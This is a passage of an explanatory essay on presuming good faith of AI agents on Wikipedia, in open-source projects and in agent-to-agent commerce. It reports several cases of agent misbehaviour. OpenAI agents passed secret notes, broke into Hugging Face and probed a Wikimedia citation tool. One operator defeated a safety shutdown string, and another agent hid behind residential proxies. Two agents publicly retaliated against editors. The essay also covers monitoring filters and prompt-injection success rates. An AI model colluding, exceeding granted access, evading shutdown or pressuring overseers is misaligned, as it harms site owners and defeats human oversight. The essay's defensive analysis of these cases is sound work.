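Keeping agents apart altogether would prevent collaboration that companies want. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was "not so surprised" by the collusion because the industry is deliberately building agents that collaborate. His company hosts spaces where people can send their agents to work together through a shared message board.

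### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI similarly holds that communication between agents can create risks but isn't inherently a problem. It has extended its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, alerts help only if staff act on them. On 27 June, staff following up an earlier alert had already linked an ExploitGym test to an improvised message board, but the team on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop.

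OpenAI also plans to train agents to resist manipulation over "non-verified channels". This would help against impostors, but most messages on the July board came from their apparent senders, who were usually trying to help. An agent that had checked every sender would still have needed a reason to refuse a genuine peer. OpenAI's plans to train models against unauthorised access and harm to third parties address this problem more directly.

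OpenAI did not publicly disclose the DseWiki incident until Reuters and the Nightingale Collective had reported it. It then described the incident as misalignment, meaning an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and compared it to cases it had already disclosed. In a statement quoted by Calcalist, the company said that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. It promised to publish a reporting framework and denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI but, according to Nolan, would not say when. Until September, the people who run open wikis had no public warning that AI agents of this kind were editing them, so they could not consider this when deciding how much good faith to presume.

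## Should open projects presume good faith of AI contributors?

Since long before AI agents arrived, Wikipedia has required anyone who wants to run a bot to explain what it will do and get approval before it changes an article. A person can edit without prior approval, and others look at the result afterwards.

A bot's operator first files a public request that describes the task, how fast the bot will edit and how closely a person will supervise it. Other editors can object or suggest changes. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of volunteers who know about bots, then usually allows a short trial, often of about 50 edits, which anyone can inspect. If the trial goes well, the group approves the bot for that task only, and the operator has to file another request for any other task.

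Editors ask more of bots because a program that misreads a census table can introduce errors into hundreds of articles overnight, with nobody checking each edit. Wikipedia's bot policy, as worded in May 2024, makes the operator responsible for the bot's edits and for repairing any damage. The bot needs its own account, with a name that shows it is automated and a user page that clearly identifies the operator's account.

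None of this implies that the operator is acting in bad faith. The Bot Approvals Group can presume that every applicant means well and still turn down a badly written bot.

### An agent that didn't ask

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several new ones. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes one of the new articles as a competent summary that could have passed a casual review. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated on 6 March. When one of them contacted the account, it immediately admitted to being an AI agent, according to ForkLog. It ran on Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act on its own.

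The agent stated on its user page that it took responsibility for checking everything it added. This assurance was of little use, since an agent can't be made to give up its own time to repair articles. TomWikiAssist (2026) acknowledged in *The Interrogation*, a post on the agent's blog, that its operator had set only a general direction and had not reviewed the edits before they went live.

Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. Lebleu didn't need to find a mistake in the articles or judge anyone's intent.

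Editors also tried to switch the agent off. One posted a string of characters that triggers safety features in Claude, and the agent stopped responding. Several days later, Lebleu asked on the account's discussion page what its purpose had been. The agent answered at length and named its operator. An editor posted the string again, but this time it didn't work. Public records of the agent's code suggest that the operator changed the code between the two attempts.

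The agent then used the same discussion page to complain about the editor, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks. It objected to the string, to the word "clanker" (a slur for robots) and to questions about who its operator was. The block prevented it from posting on the noticeboard for such complaints, so it asked an uninvolved editor to file one there. Instead, it lost access to its discussion page too. In its blog post, the agent called the block fair and the later questioning hostile, but did not mention its complaint.

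The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial firm. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026), he explained that important subjects were missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding them. He also said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, so the posts are poor evidence of what an agent does without prompting.

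Jacobs called the ban an overreaction, but the block itself doesn't seem to have been one. It only enforced a rule he could have followed by filing a request. He has a better case about what came afterwards. Editors needed to know whether a person was in charge, but by the agent's account one of them also asked for Jacobs's GitHub and LinkedIn profiles. Under the bot policy, operators only have to disclose their Wikipedia account, which can be under a pseudonym.

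The string is harder to judge. It relied on the same weakness that attackers exploit when they hide instructions in a web page, and the block had already stopped the agent from editing articles. But the editors had no other way to stop a program whose operator they couldn't reach.

On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic seem to come from ordinary homes. They blocked it too. TomWikiAssist had at least answered honestly when asked. If honesty only gets an agent blocked sooner, operators have a reason to build agents that keep quiet.

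### The rule of March 2026

On 20 March editors adopted Lebleu's proposal to broaden Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models. In December 2025 the guideline was only that people should not generate new articles from scratch. The March version prohibits using a language model to generate or rewrite the content of any article, whether the user is a person or an agent.

The rule has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and accept some of them after checking, provided the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance. By 27 March, editors had narrowed "refinements" to "basic copyedits", in the wording that Boing Boing quotes. According to the rule, editors need to be cautious even here, because a model can change the meaning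 of a sentence so that the cited source no longer supports it.

*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the rule. Earlier attempts at a rule had divided editors. Lebleu thought the mood had changed, with "holdouts of cautious optimism turning to genuine worry" (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*). One cause was workload, and *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* (404 Media, 2026) quotes a description of editors "being overwhelmed" by reports of trouble with language models.

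The argument was partly about agents. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can run "24 hours per day" and cause far more disruption than a person, even one who uses a language model. In a separate debate that had begun in February, some editors argued that the old rule against editing like a bot already covered agents. Others pointed out that an agent can work at a human pace, as TomWikiAssist had done, so a rule aimed at speed and volume wouldn't cover it. David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that even the new rule wasn't strict enough.

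The rule's stated reason is that text from language models often violates Wikipedia's core content policies, which is true whatever the motives of the person who posted it. Wikipedia's essay on large language models also appeals to fairness, citing an informal social contract under which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Someone who pastes in a page without checking it breaks this contract even if they want to help.

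Jimmy Wales gave a similar reason for refusing to let AI edit directly. He said in June 2026 that newer models make things up less often, but that the problem remains "very, very bad". Kitson (2026), in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, also reports that Wales thought agents could be useful for alerting editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

The ban was still in force in October, when IBTimes UK interviewed Lebleu for *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) about the AI text still appearing on Wikipedia.

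### Edits that nobody announced

After news reports that agents had broken into other organisations' systems, the Wikimedia Foundation searched its own sites for signs of them. On 5 October 2026 its chief product and technology officer, Selena Deckelmann, published her team's findings. The foundation believes OpenAI operated the agents involved, and it published a list of the edits.

Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation's statement on the edits at length. Readers of Wikipedia would not have come across the edits, almost all of which were tests in "sandboxes", the areas that wikis set aside for practice. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation considers these potentially malicious. It thinks the agents were trying to use the tool as a proxy to fetch data from other sites. Nobody had sought approval for any of the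 edits.

Some agents also tried and failed to break into a public note-taking tool that the foundation hosts, while others used it to take notes on their tasks. The foundation found no sign that agents had coordinated through its sites or obtained private data.

A volunteer who noticed one of the sandbox edits would probably have taken it for a newcomer trying out the software, and that mistake would have done little harm. The edits to the citation tool are more worrying because they had a purpose unrelated to the encyclopedia. Even so, a single odd change to a setting looks much like an honest mistake. The foundation's staff had to investigate before they saw a pattern, and *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Deckelmann expressed concern about the effort this had required.

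The agents cost the foundation money without editing anything. They made millions of automated requests and searched Wikidata, the foundation's database of facts, hundreds of thousands of times. Those searches may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

The foundation asked AI companies to make their systems easy to identify so that website owners can decide how those systems use their sites. OpenAI did not respond to questions for *Wikimedia Foundation* (Greig, 2026), which also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". The case for presuming good faith is supported by comparing the errors of mistaken trust with those of mistaken suspicion, and that comparison looks different when one party gets the benefits and another does the repairs.

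A label that an agent chooses for itself would not be enough. Fortune reported that roughly half of the accounts on DseWiki, the wiki that agents took over as a notice board, had names referring to OpenAI, but anyone could have registered those names.

### Agents that offer code

Open-source projects check most contributions before accepting them, so a bad one does less harm than a bad edit on Wikipedia. Their difficulty is the time checking takes.

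In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to speed up matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer on the project, turned it down. The project wanted a person who understood the change to stand behind any AI contribution, and it had set this easy task aside for newcomers to learn on. The agent then published a blog post that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and gatekeeping, and later apologised.

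Shambaugh's reason about newcomers doesn't depend on the quality of the code. An experienced volunteer could have made the change in minutes. The task was useful to the project partly because a newcomer might do it, learn how the project works and come back, and an agent that takes the task removes that opportunity.

LLVM is a set of tools for building programming languages. A proposed *LLVM AI tool policy* calls it "extractive" for contributors to submit poor work they haven't reviewed, because the project then has to put in the effort they didn't. The proposal covers comments and bug reports as well as code. It also says the project should not let AI make the final decision on whether to accept a contribution.

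In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, the author of the terminal program Ghostty, released a stricter remedy called Vouch. It lets a project accept contributions only from people vouched for by someone it trusts. Projects can also denounce people and share their lists. Hashimoto argues that writing a plausible change used to take enough effort to keep most unqualified people away, and that AI tools have removed this barrier.

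Vouch would probably stop a flood of worthless changes from new accounts. It wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan, whom the maintainer of XZ Utils would have vouched for after a year of good work. A trusted person can also still submit an agent's output without reading it. And Vouch makes every honest stranger find a sponsor before contributing. Hobby wikis lost far more good edits than bad ones when they started requiring accounts, and finding a sponsor is harder than opening an account.

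Other projects have banned some agents or are still arguing about them. Libera.Chat, a chat network that many open-source projects use, reaffirmed a ban on agents that could in theory "wander", because agents had already caused its administrators trouble (*Monthly General Meeting, July 2026*, 2026). The developers of the Rust programming language were still debating a common policy in May. *Project-wide LLM policy* (clarfonthey, 2026), which proposed one, began by asking people not to just state their opinion of language models or argue with other people's.

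### The edit, the operator or prior approval?

Suppose an agent adds population figures to 300 articles on small towns in one night, citing the census for each. Fifteen figures are wrong because the agent sometimes copied the district's population instead of the town's, but all 300 look equally plausible. If a volunteer needs five minutes to check each figure, checking them all would take 25 hours, while the operator may have spent five minutes writing the instructions.

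Editors could judge each edit without considering who or what made it. TomWikiAssist appealed to this idea in its blog post when it pointed out that its articles cited verifiable sources. There are good reasons to work this way. Editors already remove a wrong number whatever its author intended, and they often can't tell whether a person or an agent wrote something. One editor observed in the February debate that they would have to respond the same way to a human pretending to be an agent. Judging only the edit would also mean that people with a stiff prose style wouldn't have to prove they are human.

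But judging every edit takes the full 25 hours. If an editor checks only 20 of the figures, she has about a one in three chance of finding nothing wrong. If she finds a mistake, she learns that the agent is unreliable but not which of the other figures are false. The same policy is practical with people because adding the figures takes them time too. Someone who needed ten minutes to look up and add each figure would take 50 hours to add all 300, and one volunteer could easily keep up with him.

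Better agents would change the calculation. Suppose editors consider one wrong figure as bad as two hours of wasted work. If 5 percent of figures are wrong, the expected harm of leaving one unchecked is six minutes, slightly more than the five minutes it takes to check it. If only 1 percent are wrong, the expected harm is 1.2 minutes, and checking every figure wastes time. So the case for the March rule depends partly on how often models make things up, and editors should be willing to revise the rule as that changes. They would first need to measure the error rate themselves rather than rely on an agent's assurance that it has verified everything.

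A second approach is to treat the agent as a tool and presume good faith only of the person running it. Editors then don't have to ask whether a program has motives. This approach fits the case of Jacobs, who seems to have wanted to fill gaps in the encyclopedia. Editors can write to an operator like Jacobs politely, as they would to any newcomer who had misread a table.

It does nothing about the 15 wrong figures, however. The operator hasn't read them, so his sincerity is no evidence that they are right. It helps only if he also has to check the 300 figures himself or undo them all, as the bot policy would require. Then the person who decided to run the agent spends the 25 hours, and he has a reason to test it on five towns first. Sometimes there is no such person to write to. HermeneuticMind's operator is unknown, and OpenAI may never have intended its agents to edit Wikipedia. If so,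 the company meant no harm by those edits, but someone still has to find them.

Requiring approval before an agent can edit is the best way to deal with the census agent. A trial of 50 edits would take just over four hours to check and would have a more than 90% chance of including at least one wrong figure. The Bot Approvals Group could then require the operator to fix the agent before it edited the other articles. Approval also does less damage than rules that shut out human strangers. A rejected operator may be annoyed but can come back with a better agent, and Wikipedia hasn't discouraged somebody who was about to start writing articles by hand.

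A trial is weaker evidence about an agent like TomWikiAssist than about an ordinary bot. An ordinary bot does the same thing on its thousandth edit as on its tenth, so 50 good edits are strong evidence about the rest. An agent that picks its own subjects may be reliable on census tables and unreliable on medieval history, and its operator can change the model or its instructions the day after the trial. Approval would have to cover a narrow task and lapse whenever the operator made a significant change. Jacobs could have gotten approval for an agent that updated population figures, but probably not for one told to add whatever was missing.

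The approval process also constrains only operators who apply. An operator who skips it can have his agent edit through an ordinary account, at a human pace, and get the presumption of good faith that Wikipedia gives every stranger. If editors responded by suspecting every newcomer of being a program, they would drive away some of the people they most need. When an account discloses nothing, they have to fall back on judging its edits, and on checking its other contributions when something seems wrong.

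Operators might be more willing to come forward if Wikipedia offered disclosed agents something useful to do. One such job would be alerting editors to news, which was Wales's idea. The census agent could list figures it flags as possibly out of date on a discussion page instead of changing them. Volunteers would still need 25 hours to check the whole list, but they could stop after one hour, and no reader would have seen any of the 15 mistakes.

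## What safeguards let agents cooperate before they know each other?

Wikipedia can presume good faith of strangers because other safeguards protect its articles when the presumption is wrong. Each account has a name and a public list of edits, anyone can undo a change, new accounts can do less than old ones, and administrators can block people. Every approved bot also has an operator who must repair its damage. Agents from two companies that meet to do business have none of these safeguards unless somebody builds them.

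### Names and records

A Wikipedia account name links everything its owner does under it. The closest counterpart for agents is the "agent card" in the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in 2025 so that agents from different companies could exchange messages. The card is a short file, usually kept at a standard address on the owner's website. It gives the agent's name, the organisation behind it, the jobs it can do and how other programs should log in. The owner can sign the card with a secret key, as some agents on the ExploitGym message board signed their messages.

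A valid signature proves that the holder of the key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. If the key belongs to a firm's known web address, a fraudster can't pass his agent off as the firm's. But owners write their own cards, so a signature doesn't show that an agent can do the jobs listed. Signing is also optional. A new web address costs about £10 a year, while a Wikipedia account is free, but that fee won't deter a fraudster who makes £80 from each victim.

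A company registration or a bank account takes longer to replace, so a firm that has to show one will find it harder to escape a bad record. But the owner can still change the agent's model or rewrite its instructions overnight and keep the same card, so the name is more useful for knowing whom to complain to than for predicting how the agent will behave.

Wikipedia editors can settle many arguments with diffs because diffs are complete, public and not kept by the accused. Records of agents' dealings are rarely like this. A company can log every message its own agent sends and receives, so it can check later what the other side promised. But companies don't usually publish their orders and prices, so a stranger can't look through a supplier's past deals the way an editor can look through an account's contributions.

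Reputation schemes publish ratings. A good rating proves only that some account reported a good experience. Ratings are stronger evidence if only paying customers can leave them, because each fake then costs money. Suppose a marketplace takes a 10 percent commission. A seller who invents customers and buys from himself 50 times at £20 each pays £100 in commission for 50 good reviews. That would be poor value for someone selling £20 goods to a few people, but cheap for someone hoping to steal a deposit of several thousand pounds.

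### Permissions, undo and blocks

Wikipedia's user rights correspond to least privilege, the computer security principle that a program should have only the access it needs for its job. An agent that books a trip needs a calendar and a way to pay, but not the traveller's medical records.

OpenAI (2025) applied this principle to agents in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. An agent and its user should agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. The Spec suggests recording the scope in a fixed format that lists the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and before booking anything, the assistant proposes a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours. Every scope needs a shutdown timer,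 after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new scope. An agent that delegates work must make sure that the recipients keep to the same scope. OpenAI had added these rules a month earlier, and its *Model Release Notes* compare the agent to a consultant with an agreed scope of work.

An instruction not to spend more than £300 works only if the model follows it. A limit enforced by the bank is the most dependable protection on the list, because the bank will refuse any larger payment whether the agent has made a mistake, been tricked or turned against its owner.

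Limits still leave gaps. An agent that can spend £50 on each order can lose £50,000 over 1,000 orders, so it needs a limit on the total as well. Designers also can't foresee every use of a permitted tool. The agents in the ExploitGym tests were supposed to have access to the service that supplied their software, but they used it as a message board.

Agents can work in a sandbox, a separate copy of a system, so that their mistakes don't affect the real one. When its models work outside a sandbox, OpenAI wants them to prefer steps they can easily reverse, such as archiving old emails instead of deleting them, and to make a backup or do a trial run before a step they can't reverse. A buyer can get some of the same protection by paying with a card that allows refunds or by using escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the goods arrive.

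However, an agent can't take back a secret once it has shared it, and it may share one while appearing only to read a web page. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user provides her income and social security number and asks whether she qualifies for a tax credit. The assistant finds a web page that offers an instant answer if it puts both numbers into a web address. Opening that address would send her details to whoever runs the site.

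The equivalent of a Wikipedia block for an AI agent is revoking its credentials, the digital passes it uses to log in to other systems. An owner can partly automate this by issuing passes that expire after an hour unless somebody renews them. Revoking a pass prevents further use but doesn't reverse payments already made or cancel jobs already handed to other agents. It also reaches less far than a Wikipedia block, which shuts an account out of the whole encyclopedia. A hotel that stops dealing with a dishonest supplier protects only itself unless it warns other hotels, and the supplier can return with a new card.

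The last safeguard is a person or company that answers for the agent. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training to shape its models' behaviour, calls the companies and individuals who build on Claude "operators". By accepting Anthropic's usage policies, operators take responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms. Someone harmed by an agent can therefore ask its operator for a correction or a refund. This also partly answers Kauffeld's point that we presume things of people who have something to lose, because a firm with premises and regular customers has esteem to lose even though an agent does not.

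The constitution also notes that operators often aren't watching conversations live. An operator who reads the log on Monday can apologise for what the agent did on Saturday but can't stop it, so the name on the card is more useful if someone on duty can switch the agent off.

### A filter that keeps a record of each agent

A company that runs a group of agents can keep a record of each one and act on those records automatically. A system built by He et al. checks every message before delivery, blocks those that look untrustworthy and removes agents that send too many of them.

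The filter evaluates a message on six qualities: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, freedom from bias, clarity and quality of writing. The list draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's "cooperative principle". Grice thought people understand one another by assuming that a speaker is trying to make a useful contribution, whereas the filter checks whether the agent has made one.

To do this, it measures how a language model processes the message. Components called attention heads determine how much weight the model gives to each earlier word. He and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads in each. They ran it on more than 20,000 sample messages, each either sound or containing exactly one of the six faults. Faulty messages generally drew more attention than sound ones, and different faults were detectable in different heads.

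The filter then works as follows:

1. It averages each head's attention to the message across the layers, which reduces the message to 32 numbers.
2. Six simple statistical models, one for each fault, turn these numbers into the probability that the message has that fault.
3. If any of the six probabilities is above its threshold, the filter blocks the message.
4. It adds the scores to a dated record of the agent that sent the message. If it has flagged more than 80 percent of an agent's messages over the latest 20 tasks, it removes the agent.

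Factual accuracy was the hardest quality to judge. With a single threshold, the filter caught 91 percent of the messages with false claims but also flagged 33 percent of the messages without them. He and colleagues therefore used two thresholds for false claims. When a score falls between them, a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checks the claim with a web search.

They tested the system on small groups of agents that answered questions, solved maths problems and wrote short programs. Each group faced four kinds of attack. In one, an attacker intercepted and changed messages to make the group refuse its task. The others corrupted an agent's instructions, inserted errors into its messages or spread misinformation. These are the results for four agents that could all write to one another while answering physics questions. The first row shows how often the group refused, and the others how often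 it answered wrongly.

| Attack | No filter | Filter only | Filter and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted messages (refusals) | 94.6% | 23.5% | 1.4% |
| Corrupted instructions | 68.3% | 47.9% | 47.6% |
| Inserted errors | 74.5% | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| Misinformation | 63.9% | 46.8% | 46.4% |
| No attack | 39.6% | 42.6% | 42.6% |

The inserted errors had raised the share of wrong answers by about 35 percentage points, and the filter reversed roughly 25 points of that increase. It caught between 77 and 90 percent of the bad messages across all the tasks and group structures, while asking a language model to rate the messages caught only 50 to 68 percent. The filter took 0.4 seconds on average, compared with nearly 12 for the ratings, so it is worth running even when most messages are honest.

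Even when nobody was attacking, the filter flagged 7 to 10 percent of the messages on tasks that the group got right. He et al. report that the filter lowered accuracy by less than 2 percent, but their detailed results show the error rate rising by up to 4 percentage points.

The removal rule found every compromised agent and never removed an honest one. It almost ended the refusals but made little difference to the other three attacks, perhaps because the filter had already blocked most of what those agents sent.

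This perfect score depends on attackers who misbehave nearly all the time. Suppose a more careful attacker sends one bad message in every three. If the filter catches 85 percent of the bad messages and wrongly flags 8 percent of the harmless ones, it will flag about a third of the attacker's messages, which is far too few for removal. The filter would still block most of the bad messages, but the attacker could keep trying indefinitely.

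He and colleagues discuss attackers who know about the filter but didn't test it against any. They argue that designing messages to get past it would require access to the system, which outsiders don't have. But anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers posted their data and code, so an attacker could build a close copy and practise on it.

The filter also scores an agent's messages, which may not reveal its motives. Jia Tan's early contributions to XZ Utils would have given him an excellent record, while an honest agent that writes confusingly could be removed. A bad score is therefore a good reason to limit what an agent can do, but only weak evidence that it is a saboteur.

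### What developers tell their models

Owners can also rely on what a model has learned in training about dealing with other agents. Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes "principals" (Anthropic, the operator and the user), whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from everyone else in a conversation. An agent negotiating for another person is not a principal, even if it is also a copy of Claude.

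Claude should be courteous to such an agent if it shows "basic courtesy" too, but doesn't have to do what it asks. Claude can treat it with suspicion once it is clearly adversarial or shows ill intent. Wikipedia's rule similarly requires clear evidence before suspicion, but is more generous in that editors must be civil even to a proven vandal.

The same ranking applies when Claude hands out work to copies of itself. The copies treat the coordinating Claude as their operator or user, but what they send back counts only as information. If a copy returns its results with a request to delete a folder, the coordinator should consider why the request is there before acting on it.

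Askell and colleagues also have Claude give an operator less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm of an instruction rises. When a message is supposedly from the operator or Anthropic but unverified, Claude should be wary if it would give Claude more freedom and can be less wary if it would make Claude more cautious. Following a fake request to be careful usually does little harm, so Claude can often comply without finding out who sent it.

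OpenAI's October 2025 Spec ranks instructions by source, from the company's own fixed rules down through developers to users. Quoted text and tool outputs rank last and have no authority by default, and a message from another company's agent would normally arrive as one of these. The Spec's rule to "assume best intentions" applies to the people the model works for. When a model deals with an outsider through a tool, it should assess how trustworthy the outsider is and notice if the outsider asks for information the task doesn't require.

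Outside text can still gain some authority from what the user wants. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the instructions in the project's own files. Under the Spec, models should therefore ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. So a purchasing agent could add a product code to an order if the supplier's agent asks, but it should check with its owner before sending money to a different account.

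OpenAI has updated the Spec several times since then, including on 29 October 2026, when it reorganised the guidance around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version includes an updated chain of command, OpenAI's name for its ranking of instructions. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the old and new versions and finds them "philosophically and practically similar". OpenAI's notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to the ranking, so outside messages probably still rank low.

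Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree on authority, since neither lets a stranger's agent give orders by default. Anthropic adds a rule about manners, and OpenAI's 2025 text is more specific about budgets, time limits and reversible steps. An agent would benefit from both. Good manners might have prevented some of the sabotage among the three Claude agents that Anthropic gave incompatible jobs, and a spending limit protects the owner if a polite agent deals with a thief.

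Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI's rules for agents were in place well before July 2026, when its agents took assignments from one another and broke into Hugging Face. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented compliance tests that covered text conversations but not yet agents' actions.

A narrower measure is how often a model resists instructions hidden in outside content. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's figures for a model released this autumn. It resisted 99.99 percent of direct attempts to override its instructions, but only 97.13 percent of attempts hidden in material it was reading. That score is good for a single web page but worrying for an agent that reads thousands. If each hidden attempt succeeded 2.87 percent of the time, independently of the others, an attacker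 would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts, and about a 95 percent chance in 100. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker can vary the wording until something works. An owner should therefore set the agent's permissions assuming that some message will eventually fool it.

### Zero trust and the price of checking

Many security specialists would go further and adopt "zero trust", an approach to computer security that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set out in a 2020 standard. Companies used to guard the edge of their networks and largely trust whatever was inside, so an intruder who got in could move around freely. Under zero trust, being inside the network or using a company-owned computer isn't enough to get access. The system first checks who is asking and whether they are allowed to have what they requested.

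The case for applying this to agents is strong. Attackers can take over an honest agent with a well-placed sentence, so its past good behaviour is weak evidence that its current message can be trusted. If the agents it works with are copies of it, the same sentence may work on them too.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has similarly argued that companies should treat their own advanced models like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, The Next Web reported in October 2026. He said an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. The comparison is useful because an organisation can take precautions with insiders without accusing anybody, as a bank does when it requires two signatures on large transfers.

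The main objection is that agents that never stop checking may never act, as happened to one model in Chen's locked-room game. Too many checks can also make each check less reliable. OpenAI warns that if an agent asks its user to confirm every trivial step, the user may get into the habit of approving everything.

No one can verify everything, because each check relies on something else. The filter built by He and colleagues consults Gemini about doubtful facts, and Gemini relies on pages that someone else wrote. An agent that refused to rely on anything unverified could not complete even a simple task such as buying a towel.

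This objection applies to the slogan of zero trust more than to its practice. Zero trust requires systems to verify identity and permission, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. It doesn't require them to verify sincerity, which they couldn't do anyway. So an agent can check every signature and enforce every spending limit while presuming that the other party means well. Wikipedia's software similarly checks whether an account is old enough to edit a protected page, whatever other editors think of the person using it.

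The two sides still disagree about claims that are slow or expensive to check, such as whether a supplier has the goods it is offering. Weighing the time and money a check takes against the harm it would prevent works better than a strict reading of zero trust, under which the agent must verify the claim or walk away. The agent can then take a small risk on an unverified claim and refuse a large one.

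Permissions limit how much an agent can lose, but the agent must still interpret a late delivery or a wrong invoice and decide whether to respond with a question, a penalty or a complaint to other buyers. The presumption of good faith matters in these decisions because an agent that treats every error as an attack will lose honest partners and may provoke the hostility it expects.

Together, these safeguards protect outsiders less well than owners. The two heating firms' agents that agreed to overcharge a household could have had verified identities and modest spending limits, and been polite throughout. A firm has little reason to limit its agent in ways that mainly benefit its customers, so customers' protection has to come from the law or whoever runs the marketplace.

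### Buying towels from a stranger

Suppose a hotel needs 400 bath towels by 1 March. The owner gives her purchasing agent a budget of £2,500 and lets it spend up to £300 before delivery without asking her. The hotel's bank enforces the £300 limit. The agent has no access to guests' records, and its authority ends on 1 March.

An unfamiliar supplier's agent answers the hotel's request for quotes. The hotel's purchasing agent checks the signature on the other agent's card and looks up the firm in the public register of companies. Both checks are automatic and take almost no effort, so it makes them every time. They show that the message came from the holder of the firm's key and that a company of that name exists. The purchasing agent then replies politely with the quantity and the date. It has no reason yet to ask whether the supplier is honest, because the hotel could lose at most a little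 time.

The supplier offers the towels at £6 each, £2,400 in all, and its agent asks for copies of the other quotes "to speed up matching". The purchasing agent treats the request as information about what the supplier wants. It declines because the other firms' prices are confidential and the order doesn't depend on sharing them. Plenty of honest sellers would like to see their rivals' prices, so the request isn't good evidence of bad faith.

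From here on the hotel could lose money. Someone there could telephone the firm and one of its customers, using numbers that didn't come from the supplier's agent, which would take about £10 worth of time. The call is worth making when the expected loss it prevents is more than £10. If it always exposes a cheat, these are the break-even points:

| What the hotel would be risking | Possible loss | The call pays if more than |
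|---|---|---|
| Payment for five sample towels | £40 | 1 in 4 such suppliers cheat |
| A deposit of £300 | £300 | 1 in 30 cheat |
| The deposit the supplier first asks for | £1,200 | 1 in 120 cheat |
| The balance after a £300 deposit | £2,100 | 1 in 210 cheat |

The agent orders the samples without a call. They arrive on time and wash well, which shows that the supplier can get decent towels. They are weaker evidence that it will deliver 400, because a swindler would send £40 worth of towels to collect £1,200.

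The supplier then asks for half the price in advance. The agent offers £300 now and the rest on delivery, truthfully explaining that this is its limit with any new supplier, so an honest firm can accept without feeling accused. The supplier agrees. The owner doesn't know whether more than one in 30 such firms cheat, so she has somebody make the call. The firm answers, the customer is satisfied, and the agent pays the deposit.

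The day before delivery, a correctly signed message gives a new bank account for the remaining £2,100. Sending false bank details is a common fraud against businesses, so cheating is much more likely in this message than in the supplier's dealings as a whole. The signature doesn't prove that the supplier sent the message, because a thief may have stolen the key or taken over the supplier's agent. The purchasing agent stops and asks its owner, who rings the number she used before and learns that the supplier's manager has never heard of the new account.

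The supplier was acting in good faith, as the hotel had assumed, but the hotel was still right not to believe the message from the supplier's agent. The supplier's manager revokes the stolen key and issues a new one, and the hotel's owner confirms the new key with him by telephone before her agent accepts any more messages.

When the towels arrive, the porter counts 380. The purchasing agent pays £1,980 to the original account, holds back £120 for the 20 missing towels and asks what happened to them. The supplier's agent finds that one carton was left off the van, and it arrives two days later. The purchasing agent then pays the £120 and records the whole exchange, including the attempted fraud. Because of that record, the owner may allow the supplier a £600 deposit next time. But one delivery of towels would be very little evidence for trusting the supplier if it asked for £20,000 in advance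 to refurnish the hotel.
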